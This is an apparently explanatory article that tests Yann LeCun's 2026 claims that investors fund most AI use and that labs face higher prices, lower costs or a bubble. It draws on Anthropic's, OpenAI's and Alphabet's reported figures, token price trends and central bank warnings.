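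LeCun had also tried to make it harder for Musk to hire researchers. He made his 2024 criticism in reply to a job advert, while he worked for a company that was competing with xAI for them. Two years later he told CNBC that Musk would find it very hard to hire researchers, though LeCun's own posts had probably changed few people's minds.

Independent test scores broadly matched LeCun's view of how good Grok was in June, so readers don't have to take his word for it. His claim that top researchers won't work for Musk is harder to check, so his history with Musk matters most in judging that claim.

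## Whether investors are paying for AI use

LeCun told CNBC that "all of those companies are losing money" and that investors fund most people's use of AI. He was right about OpenAI, which lost more than $10 billion in each of the two quarters from April to September 2026. If he was including Google, he was wrong, because its parent, Alphabet, makes an operating profit of about $40 billion a quarter. Anthropic was nearing the end of its first quarter with an operating profit when he spoke, but it made a small loss in the next one.

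Most people who use AI probably pay nothing for it, so someone else has to cover the cost, though not necessarily investors. Anthropic's paying customers bring in far more than it costs to answer all users' questions, and Google can draw on its advertising profits. OpenAI is the only one of the three that may be relying on investors to cover the cost of answering questions, and the figures published so far aren't enough to tell whether it is.

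### How a lab can profit on every answer and still lose money

A lab's serving cost is what it spends on compute to answer its users. Its gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost, so a lab that takes in $100 and spends $40 on serving has a gross margin of 60%. The lab also has to pay for training new models, research, salaries and sales. If these cost more than the remaining $60, it makes an operating loss.

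Serving costs rise with every question users ask, while the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it. A lab with a good gross margin therefore earns something on each new customer, but it can still lose money until it has enough customers to cover the cost of training.

A hypothetical lab has 100 users. Five are subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $10 to serve, because they use it heavily. The other 95 pay nothing and cost $1 each. The lab earns $100 a month but spends $145 serving users ($50 on subscribers and $95 on the rest), so investors have to cover $45 a month before any training costs. LeCun's description fits this lab, even though it makes $10 a month on each subscriber.

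Changing any one of several numbers is enough to turn the result around.

| What changes | Monthly revenue | Serving cost | Left before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $145 | −$45 |
| Ten people subscribe instead of five | $200 | $190 | $10 |
| The subscription costs $30 instead of $20 | $150 | $145 | $5 |
| A free user costs 50 cents instead of $1 | $100 | $97.50 | $2.50 |
| Advertisers pay 50 cents per free user | $147.50 | $145 | $2.50 |

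With ten subscribers, 90% of the users still pay nothing, but subscription fees now cover the cost of serving them. If the lab also spends $100 a month on training, it has an operating loss of $90 a month, which investors cover. LeCun would be right that this lab loses money but wrong that investors fund its users, because the investors' money goes toward training the next model.

LeCun did not make this distinction when he inferred from the companies' losses that investors fund people's use of AI. An operating loss shows only that investors are covering some of a company's costs, not that those costs come from people's use.

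### What the labs' accounts show

LeCun gave his warning in June 2026, when AI companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the American securities regulator a draft of its prospectus. OpenAI did the same on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, and SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, so its figures come from documents that journalists have seen.

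The table gives the main results. "Adjusted" margins leave out some costs, chiefly shares given to staff as pay. A few entries are calculated from others, including Anthropic's first-quarter loss and OpenAI's full loss for July to September.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
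| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI | 2025, full year | $13.1 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion | — |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | — | −150% |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion | −109% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $127.6 billion | Profit of $40.6 billion | — |

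xAI's losses fit LeCun's claim too, at least in June, though rent from Colossus has since probably made SpaceX's AI segment profitable.

### Anthropic

There was reason in June to doubt that Anthropic was losing money. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company projected an operating profit of $559 million for April to June, about 5% of revenue. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%. The first figure was the company's own forecast and the second was an outside estimate, so LeCun had some grounds for ignoring them. But Anthropic later beat its forecast, with an operating profit of $974 million.

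The improvement came from revenue growing much faster than compute costs. *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute and related infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents. LeCun's description would have been accurate a year earlier, when Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute costs.

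EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The expense seems to cover training models as well as running them for users. Even if all of it had gone to running them, Anthropic would have had 45% of its revenue left for the half-year and 52% for the second quarter.

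The true gross margin is probably higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes a much larger figure, 85%, from the filing. Anthropic's operating margin has never been close to that, so the figure is most likely a gross margin for all or part of the business. If it applied to the whole company in the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on serving its users and most of the other $3.9 billion of compute on training and research, though that split is a rough guess. Companies can also count the cost of free users as marketing, which makes the gross margin look better than it is.

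Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in July to September, losing $567 million. Its adjusted margin for the quarter was 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes shares given to staff and donations. The shares make up most of the roughly $3.1 billion difference, which may also include donations. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. In that sense, investors covered about $3 billion of Anthropic's costs that quarter, though they were paying its employees rather than subsidising the use of its AI.

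Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest that any company has recorded in six months. The loss has little bearing on LeCun's claim, because most of it came from accounting charges. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion came from the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation goes up, so does the value of the shares it owes the lenders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to similar revaluations. A similar accounting charge made up $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

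Cash flow shows more clearly who has been paying for AI use. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 and that it spent $482 million on equipment and other capital goods. That left about $3.45 billion. In the first half of 2025, its operations used $1.5 billion in cash.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. By those figures, it has used about $10 billion of investors' money since 2021. Tully puts its cash at $122 billion, which would make the amount used nearer $20 billion. Either amount is less than the $33 billion that customers paid Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that only two companies outside banking, Google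 and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June.

Anthropic's capital spending is tiny because it rents most of its compute, so shareholders in other companies, such as SpaceX, have paid for the chips. This counts in LeCun's favour, but Anthropic pays SpaceX a high rent, so the arrangement looks more like ordinary leasing than a subsidy.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the strongest example for LeCun's argument. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue covered 38% of those costs, and for a company like this the rest comes mostly from investors. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its largest shareholders, so some of the investors' money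 went back to an investor.

The picture in 2026 is a little better. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Customers covered 40% of its adjusted costs in the second quarter and 48% in the third. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cautions that the adjusted loss leaves out shares given to staff, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, and that an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent.

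OpenAI's revenue isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts the full price when a cloud company such as Amazon sells Claude to a customer, while OpenAI counts only its share of some similar sales of its models. This somewhat exaggerates the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion. It can't explain why one company roughly breaks even and the other loses billions, because counting a partner's share adds the same amount to revenue and costs.

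As reported, neither the accounts for 2025 nor the quarterly figures separate the cost of answering users from the cost of training models, so the most important part of LeCun's claim remains open. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion. If more than $10 billion of that went on answering users, investors were paying for people's use of ChatGPT. Otherwise, customers as a group covered the full cost of the answers, and investors paid for new models, staff and everything else.

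Both are plausible, since OpenAI has an enormous number of free users, which raises its serving costs, and is also training models that compete with the best in the world. Dina reports that by the end of September its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, so customers were by then covering a larger share of its costs than they had over the quarter as a whole. Even at that rate, with costs unchanged, OpenAI would have lost over $8 billion in three months.

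### Google

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* uses "those companies" to mean such labs, which would leave out Google. On that reading, Google's profits don't contradict LeCun, but they matter for his conclusion because Google offers a free chatbot to about as many people as OpenAI does and doesn't need investors to keep it running.

Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) shows that Alphabet's operating profit for July to September rose 30% in a year to $40.58 billion, and that operating profit at Google Cloud, which sells AI and computing to businesses, tripled to $11.12 billion. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. The results for Cloud and for the much larger search and advertising business don't show Gemini separately, so it may well lose money by itself. If it does, Google's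 advertisers and business customers are in effect paying for it.

Alphabet has started to need outside money to pay for construction. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent a record $51.4 billion on capital goods in the quarter, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes over the same three months, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Some of that roughly $41 billion from investors and lenders will pay for chips that answer free questions in future. It isn't paying for today's answers, because Alphabet makes an operating profit even after deducting depreciation on the chips it already has.

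### Businesses, subscribers and free users

LeCun said that investors fund AI use "for most people", and whether that is right depends on what he was counting. Most users pay little or nothing, while a much smaller group provides most of the revenue and probably accounts for a large share of the computing. A programmer whose agents work all day uses far more tokens than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

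Businesses are the most important customers. Before the filing came out, PitchBook put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. OpenAI began with a consumer product, but its president, Greg Brockman, says businesses now bring in over half of its revenue. The Decoder mentions that Altman had recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue", which suggests that investors aren't paying most of it for them.

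Investors may be paying for some AI use indirectly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided more than $8 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Some of Anthropic's customers are probably software companies that build Claude into their own products, and young software companies often run at a loss. If one of them buys $100 of Claude with its investors' money and resells it for $80, Anthropic records $100 of revenue, but the software company's investors have covered $20 of it. This possibility is the best defense of LeCun's claim against Anthropic's results, but nobody has published an estimate of how common such indirect funding is.

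LeCun is almost certainly right that most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The share who pay is uncertain, but the revenue figures limit it. If businesses bring in over half of OpenAI's revenue, everyone else brought in less than $5 billion in the third quarter, or at most about $1.7 billion a month. At $20 a month each, that is at most 83 million subscribers, or 7% of users. Cheaper plans would make the number larger, and some people have access through an employer. But if half of the 1.2 billion subscribed, they would be paying less than $3 a month on average.

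Subscribers can also cost more than they pay, because a flat monthly fee is the same for light and heavy users. On the invented lab's $20 plan, a subscriber who costs $10 to serve brings in a $10 profit. One who runs agents all month might cost $50, and the lab would then lose $30, more than it loses on 29 free users.

Free users bring in a little money through advertising. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said the adverts were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Spread over 1.2 billion users, that is about 7 cents each a month. The invented lab would need 47 cents from each free user to break even before training costs. OpenAI's costs per user may be much lower than the example's, but adverts probably don't yet pay for free use of ChatGPT.

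Customers' and investors' money is pooled, so nobody can trace which of it pays for a particular answer. A better test is what would happen if investors refused to put in any more. Google could carry on but build fewer data centres. Anthropic could also carry on, and in the second quarter its revenue would have covered its training costs too. OpenAI would have to cut its costs roughly in half by training far less, restricting free use, or both. How much free use it could keep depends on its serving costs, which it hasn't published.

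A lab that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to better ones. So OpenAI can't keep its users over a few years without the training that investors now pay for. This claim is weaker than LeCun's but well supported.

### Whether the losses are an ordinary investment

Even if investors are covering OpenAI's losses, they may have good reason to, and LeCun's remark leaves out what they expect in return. Companies often spend money for years before they earn it back, and people don't usually call it a subsidy when investors fund a bridge that hasn't opened yet.

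Gizmodo's comparison with Uber is a version of this reply. Uber lost investors' money for years, and people who predicted its collapse were wrong. Gizmodo noted that interest rates were close to zero in those years, but added that AI companies had been able to raise nearly endless money without that help. They could still raise large sums on 19 November, when Anthropic's listing brought in $81.3 billion, more than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day 17% above their offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

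The first limit of the Uber comparison is scale. Uber's largest annual operating loss was about $8.6 billion, in 2019. OpenAI now loses more than that every three months, so investors who could afford to wait for Uber to become profitable may not be able to do the same for OpenAI.

Uber also waited for competitors to give up, and in many cities they did. But OpenAI competes with Google, which can pay for Gemini out of its profits indefinitely, and with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. If OpenAI raised its prices sharply, its customers could switch to one of these. On the other hand, the labs are in a better position than Uber was because the cost of serving an AI model falls every year, while Uber still has to pay a driver for each ride.

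Training is the hardest part to fit into the comparison. Uber could keep using the same app for years with modest improvements, but a lab has to keep building new models. The invented lab with ten subscribers has $10 left every month after serving its users. If it spends $100 once on a model that keeps those customers for a year, it earns $120 and the investors gain $20. If a competitor's better model takes the customers away after six months, the lab earns only $60 and the investors lose $40.

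The second outcome is a danger because models become outdated quickly, as Grok 4.5 did in July. If labs have to replace their models every few months just to keep their customers, training is closer to a running cost than to a long-term investment like a bridge, and LeCun is right to count it against them. Anthropic's second quarter is evidence that a lab can pay for this constant retraining out of revenue, but it was only one good quarter, and the company expects more losses.

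Anthropic has also promised to spend much more. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts for compute and equipment. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. At its July to September rate, it would take six and a half years to bring in that much revenue. Parekh puts all its commitments at about $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time.

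Williams calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Even the slower rate would bring it to that level in about a year if it lasted. If growth slowed much further, Anthropic would have to pay for idle chips with money it raised from shareholders, and LeCun's description would fit the company much better than it did in June.

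## Higher prices, lower costs or a collapse

LeCun said that AI labs will have to raise prices or cut costs, or there will be "a big bubble explosion". Some reports left out the option of cutting costs. Paul wrote that LeCun expected the companies to raise prices or face the explosion, which makes LeCun sound surer than he was that AI will get more expensive. TechSpot and The Decoder both included cost cuts.

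The collapse LeCun warned of had not happened by early December 2026. AI shares had fallen sharply since the end of October, but no major lab had failed, and Anthropic had just completed the largest stock-market listing ever. A bigger problem with LeCun's choice between higher prices, lower costs and a collapse is that it leaves out growth, which did much to get Anthropic out of its losses in the spring.

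### Growth, advertising and other ways out

A lab with a good gross margin can become profitable by growing, without changing its prices or its cost per answer. In the autumn, OpenAI seemed on course to do so. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue grew about twice as fast as its adjusted costs. At those rates, revenue would have caught up with costs in about a year.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal target, which must have been around $62 billion. Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*.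 The Journal's sources mainly blamed the weak reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. Two months is a short time, and the next model may do better. But OpenAI can't count on growing out of its losses if one disappointing release can stop its growth.

OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Advertising can bring in a lot of money without charging users more, as it does for Google's search engine. But for now, the advertising revenue OpenAI forecast in August would cover only about 2% of its adjusted losses.

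Labs could also cut costs, one of the options LeCun gives them, by slowing down their training. They will probably have to do this eventually, whatever their investors decide. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train the most capable language models grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the largest training runs need twice as big a share of the world's new chips every year. But a lab that slows down alone will lose customers to the others.

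Finally, investors could keep paying. Faisal reports that OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both less than it had planned. At the third quarter's rate, $20 billion would cover less than six months of adjusted losses. Investors who expect OpenAI to dominate a huge market could reasonably keep funding it for years, but they would have to provide about that much twice a year.

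### How far prices can rise

Businesses and programmers usually pay one price per million tokens for the text they send to a model (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). The table gives the list prices of some leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and of two cheaper competitors.

| Model | Company | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
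|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | June 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | $2 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | $5 | $30 |
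| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | August 2026 | $2 | $6 |

LeCun said that prices were going up. At OpenAI, the input price of the leading model quadrupled in 11 months and the output price tripled. Google's prices rose less. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds in 2025, but it has since added Fable, which is more expensive to use.

Subscription prices have been much steadier. OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus when it launched the plan in February 2023, and still did at the end of 2025. Anthropic's and Google's basic plans cost about the same. All three companies added more expensive plans for heavy users, which in 2025 cost up to $200 a month at OpenAI and Anthropic and $250 at Google.

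OpenAI would have had to more than double its prices without losing any customers to break even in the third quarter through price increases alone. If it had instead charged 40% more and spent a third less, its revenue would have roughly matched its adjusted costs, again assuming no customers left.

Businesses were already complaining about the cost of AI when LeCun spoke. Sam Altman called it a "huge issue" in a livestream that Axios covered on 2 June in *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). He repeated what he called a meme among clients, "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1." Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs* adds that, according to Altman, clients had never raised the problem before. The Miami Herald reported that cost had become their second most common complaint, though early in the year "nobody cared about costs". On 18 June, the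 day of LeCun's interview, Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* that companies were starting to count what they spent.

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, the Miami Herald reports, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent. The limit shows that Uber won't pay whatever the labs ask. But it is 75 times the price of a basic subscription, so Uber evidently thinks a programmer with a good agent is worth a lot of money. Cases like this are evidence that AI bills have grown faster than budgets, not that customers think AI isn't worth the price.

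Competition probably limits prices more than customers' budgets do. Any company with suitable chips can offer the free Chinese models, so the price of using them can't stay far above the cost of running them. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in July that a "token pricing crunch" had led to a surge of American interest in these models. He cites figures showing that DeepSeek and Qwen alone made up 25% of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, but he warns that its customers are far from typical.

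American companies are undercutting the leaders too. Evans reports that Mark Zuckerberg called current models too expensive and offered developers Meta's own, and that Microsoft was apparently replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in parts of Excel and Outlook. SpaceX charges a fifth as much for Grok's output as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6 Sol's. So xAI, which LeCun dismissed as unable to compete, is among the companies making it harder for OpenAI to take his advice and raise prices.

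The Chinese government could unintentionally help the American labs by restricting exports of open models. According to Evans, Reuters reported in July that the government was considering such controls. People would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those would be out of date within months.

### Why bills grow while tokens get cheaper

LeCun complained that running costs are falling too slowly. Outsiders can't see what the labs spend on each answer, so researchers measure prices instead.

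Epoch AI tracked how the price of a model that could match well-known models' scores on six tests changed over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across the different scores, the yearly fall ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear that the fastest declines, which were also the most recent, will last.

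Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used a different method and found slower declines. He combined OpenRouter's prices for 318 models with Epoch AI's records and 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026, then sorted the models into tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, or fell by about 47% and 36% a year. These declines are slower than Epoch AI's at least partly because the models in each tier keep improving. A customer who buys each year's mid-tier model gets a better model as well as a lower price, while Epoch AI measures only the fall in price for a fixed level of quality.

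Neither measure accounts for how many tokens a task takes, and that number has risen a great deal. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, for a total of $1. If the cost per token then halves but an agent uses three times as many tokens, the same task costs $1.50, or 50% more. The agent may do the task much better for the extra money.

Altman said on the livestream that the largest user of tokens at OpenAI uses about 100 billion a month. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price for input alone, those tokens would cost $500,000 a month, although labs usually discount text that an agent sends repeatedly.

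When customers pay by the token, heavier use raises their bills and brings the lab more revenue. LeCun's worry about costs therefore applies much more to subscriptions and free use than to the business customers who provide most of the labs' revenue.

Falling prices can also hurt the labs. Some of the decline that Epoch AI measured came from better chips and more efficient models, which reduce a lab's costs. The rest may have come from competitors accepting thinner margins. When a rival halves its price, OpenAI has to respond whether or not its own costs have fallen.

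### Three things a "bubble explosion" could mean

LeCun didn't define the explosion in the quoted remarks. He could have meant a crash in AI shares, the failure of a lab such as OpenAI, or data centres that nobody will pay to use. Any of these could happen without the other two.

A company can survive a crash in its share price. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company went on to become one of the largest in the world. Investors in 1999 were right about how important the internet would become, but most of them paid too much for internet shares.

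A lab can fail while demand for AI keeps growing. If OpenAI ran out of money, its users would still want answers, and Google, Anthropic and others would be glad to supply them. OpenAI's investors would lose a great deal, but other companies would soon be using most of its chips.

Unused data centres would do the most lasting damage. Telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. Their cables were still useful years later, when internet traffic had caught up, but AI chips become outdated in a few years. A data centre owner who waits that long for customers may have little left to rent out.

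LeCun was talking about investors who stop paying, so his remark best fits a crash in shares or a failed lab. Lower AI prices could even prevent empty data centres, since people use more AI when it costs less.

### How a funding stop would spread

An invented example shows how one lab's trouble could spread to companies that never invested in it. A lab signs a contract to pay a data-centre company $10 billion a year for five years. The data-centre company relies on that contract to borrow $30 billion and spends most of it on chips. In the second year, the lab's investors refuse to invest more and the lab stops paying.

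The data-centre company now has to find another tenant quickly or miss its loan payments. Either way it cancels its next order of chips, so the chip maker's sales fall. The lenders can seize the chips, but other lenders may be selling the same kind at the same time, which would push the price down. People who own shares in any of these companies become poorer and spend less.

Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a buyer has pledged for a loan, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's latest *Financial Stability Report*. In a collapse, a chip maker with such guarantees would lose sales and have to pay out on them at the same time. Chip makers and large cloud companies also buy shares in the same customers, which is often called circular financing. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down*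 describes how Nvidia finances data centres built around its own chips.

Many of these obligations don't appear on balance sheets as debt. The Fed estimates that leases yet to begin and data centre guarantees total about $3 trillion, according to iFeng's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) put big technology companies' commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion by mid-2026, according to the Chinese finance site CFi's *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026). The two central banks probably counted different things. Borrowers have used such promises as security for loans from banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and disclose much less.

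Big technology companies strengthen the chain when they guarantee a data centre's rent, because a very rich company will then owe the money if a lab can't pay. But the guarantee shifts the loss to that company, and the same few companies have backed a great many projects.

### What central banks and economists expect

Others shared LeCun's concern at the time. On 30 May, the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported an ECB warning that large AI companies might be overvalued and that European finance was exposed to American private lenders. The Next Web's article on the interview described the worry about a bubble as "not a fringe" one.

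Official warnings became more detailed on 9 November, when Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said AI investment could threaten financial stability if returns disappoint or profits arrive late. He also said the investment was helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

The Fed published its report four days later. According to Yicai's summary, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially solid companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. AI was also the risk that market participants mentioned most in the Fed's survey. iFeng notes that they answered in September and October, before the recent trouble at Nvidia.

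In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies weren't financing the boom with debt. Shareholders who lose money are poorer, but they don't have to repay anyone. A year later, AI companies and their suppliers owed much more, which weakened this reason for calm.

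The ECB made the sharpest comparison on 18 November, when it said the AI boom had similarities with both the dotcom bubble and the subprime mortgage crisis. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. CFi reports that the ECB thinks debt-funded construction could leave too much capacity and cause losses for lenders even if AI transforms the world economy. The bank thought "a shift in the AI narrative" could suddenly push prices down, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). It also warned, the day before Anthropic's record listing, that a wave of large stock-market listings can be a sign of excess late in a boom, as Euronews reported in *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

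None of these institutions predicted a crash. Central banks publish warnings twice a year, and most of the dangers they describe never happen. Their figures on debt are therefore better evidence than their warnings.

Economists who have estimated the damage from a bust mostly expect it to be modest, at least in the United States. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Fed's economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. Construction and equipment spending above the old trend had reached 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) by the third quarter of 2026, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the chips and other equipment were imported and imports don't count toward GDP. Including the stock-market gains from the boom raised the effect to about 0.6% of GDP.

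Furman then estimated the opposite case. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession". Capital Economics, a research firm, also thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services holds up. It expects economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

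Other estimates of the boom's effect are larger. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said AI investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Imports may explain most of the difference, if Slok counted the full price of foreign chips. Furman's approach is better for judging the effects of a bust, because cancelling an order for a Taiwanese chip would eliminate few American jobs.

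Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the Fed model behind his estimate tends to show small responses and has important limitations in dealing with the financial system, where the ECB and the Fed see the danger. His figures are a good guide to what happens if shareholders lose money and builders stop building, but they are little help in estimating the effects of a chain of unpaid loans. Without such a chain, the housing bust of 2008 would have been much milder.

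The boom may also get much bigger before it ends. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who studies property finance, projects that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecom networks took in their day. If he is right, a bust in 2029 would do more harm than one today.

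### The case against a bubble

The best argument against a bubble is that customers are paying for AI on a scale that hardly anyone expected, as Anthropic's accounts show. AI chips are also scarce, which is why Google was willing to rent them from Musk. In 2000, by contrast, much of the new fibre-optic cable was unused while its owners were still borrowing to lay more.

Yicai reports that analysts' forecasts of American companies' profits for the following year rose faster than share prices over the past year, so prices fell relative to expected profits. The Fed still considers shares expensive. The lower ratio reassures only people who trust the forecasts, and the ECB's main complaint is that the forecasts are so ambitious.

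Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager, argued in November that the AI boom was much bigger than any one company. If Nvidia's chips stopped being the best, he said, people would buy someone else's. Share prices that day were consistent with his view. Nvidia fell by 4.3% after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, but its competitors AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

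Future demand is harder to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all and that it had so far had little effect on productivity. They finished most of their analysis in June, the month of LeCun's interview. An optimist could see a huge market that the labs have barely reached, but firms that have seen little benefit from AI may not want much more of it, particularly if the price goes up.

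### Shares and funding since June

Over the summer, investors seemed untroubled by LeCun's warning. SpaceX paid for Cursor with its own shares, and there was no sign that investors in general were about to stop funding AI labs.

Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). On 4 December they fell another 7.8%, and the shares of Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, reached their lowest price in more than three years. The reasons included OpenAI's stalled revenue and a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The report came a day after senators questioned Huang about chips that may have been diverted to banned buyers.

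The decline has so far mostly been limited to AI stocks. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most American shares rose on 4 December. The Nasdaq closed that day about 5% lower than on 12 November, a normal drop for a bad month.

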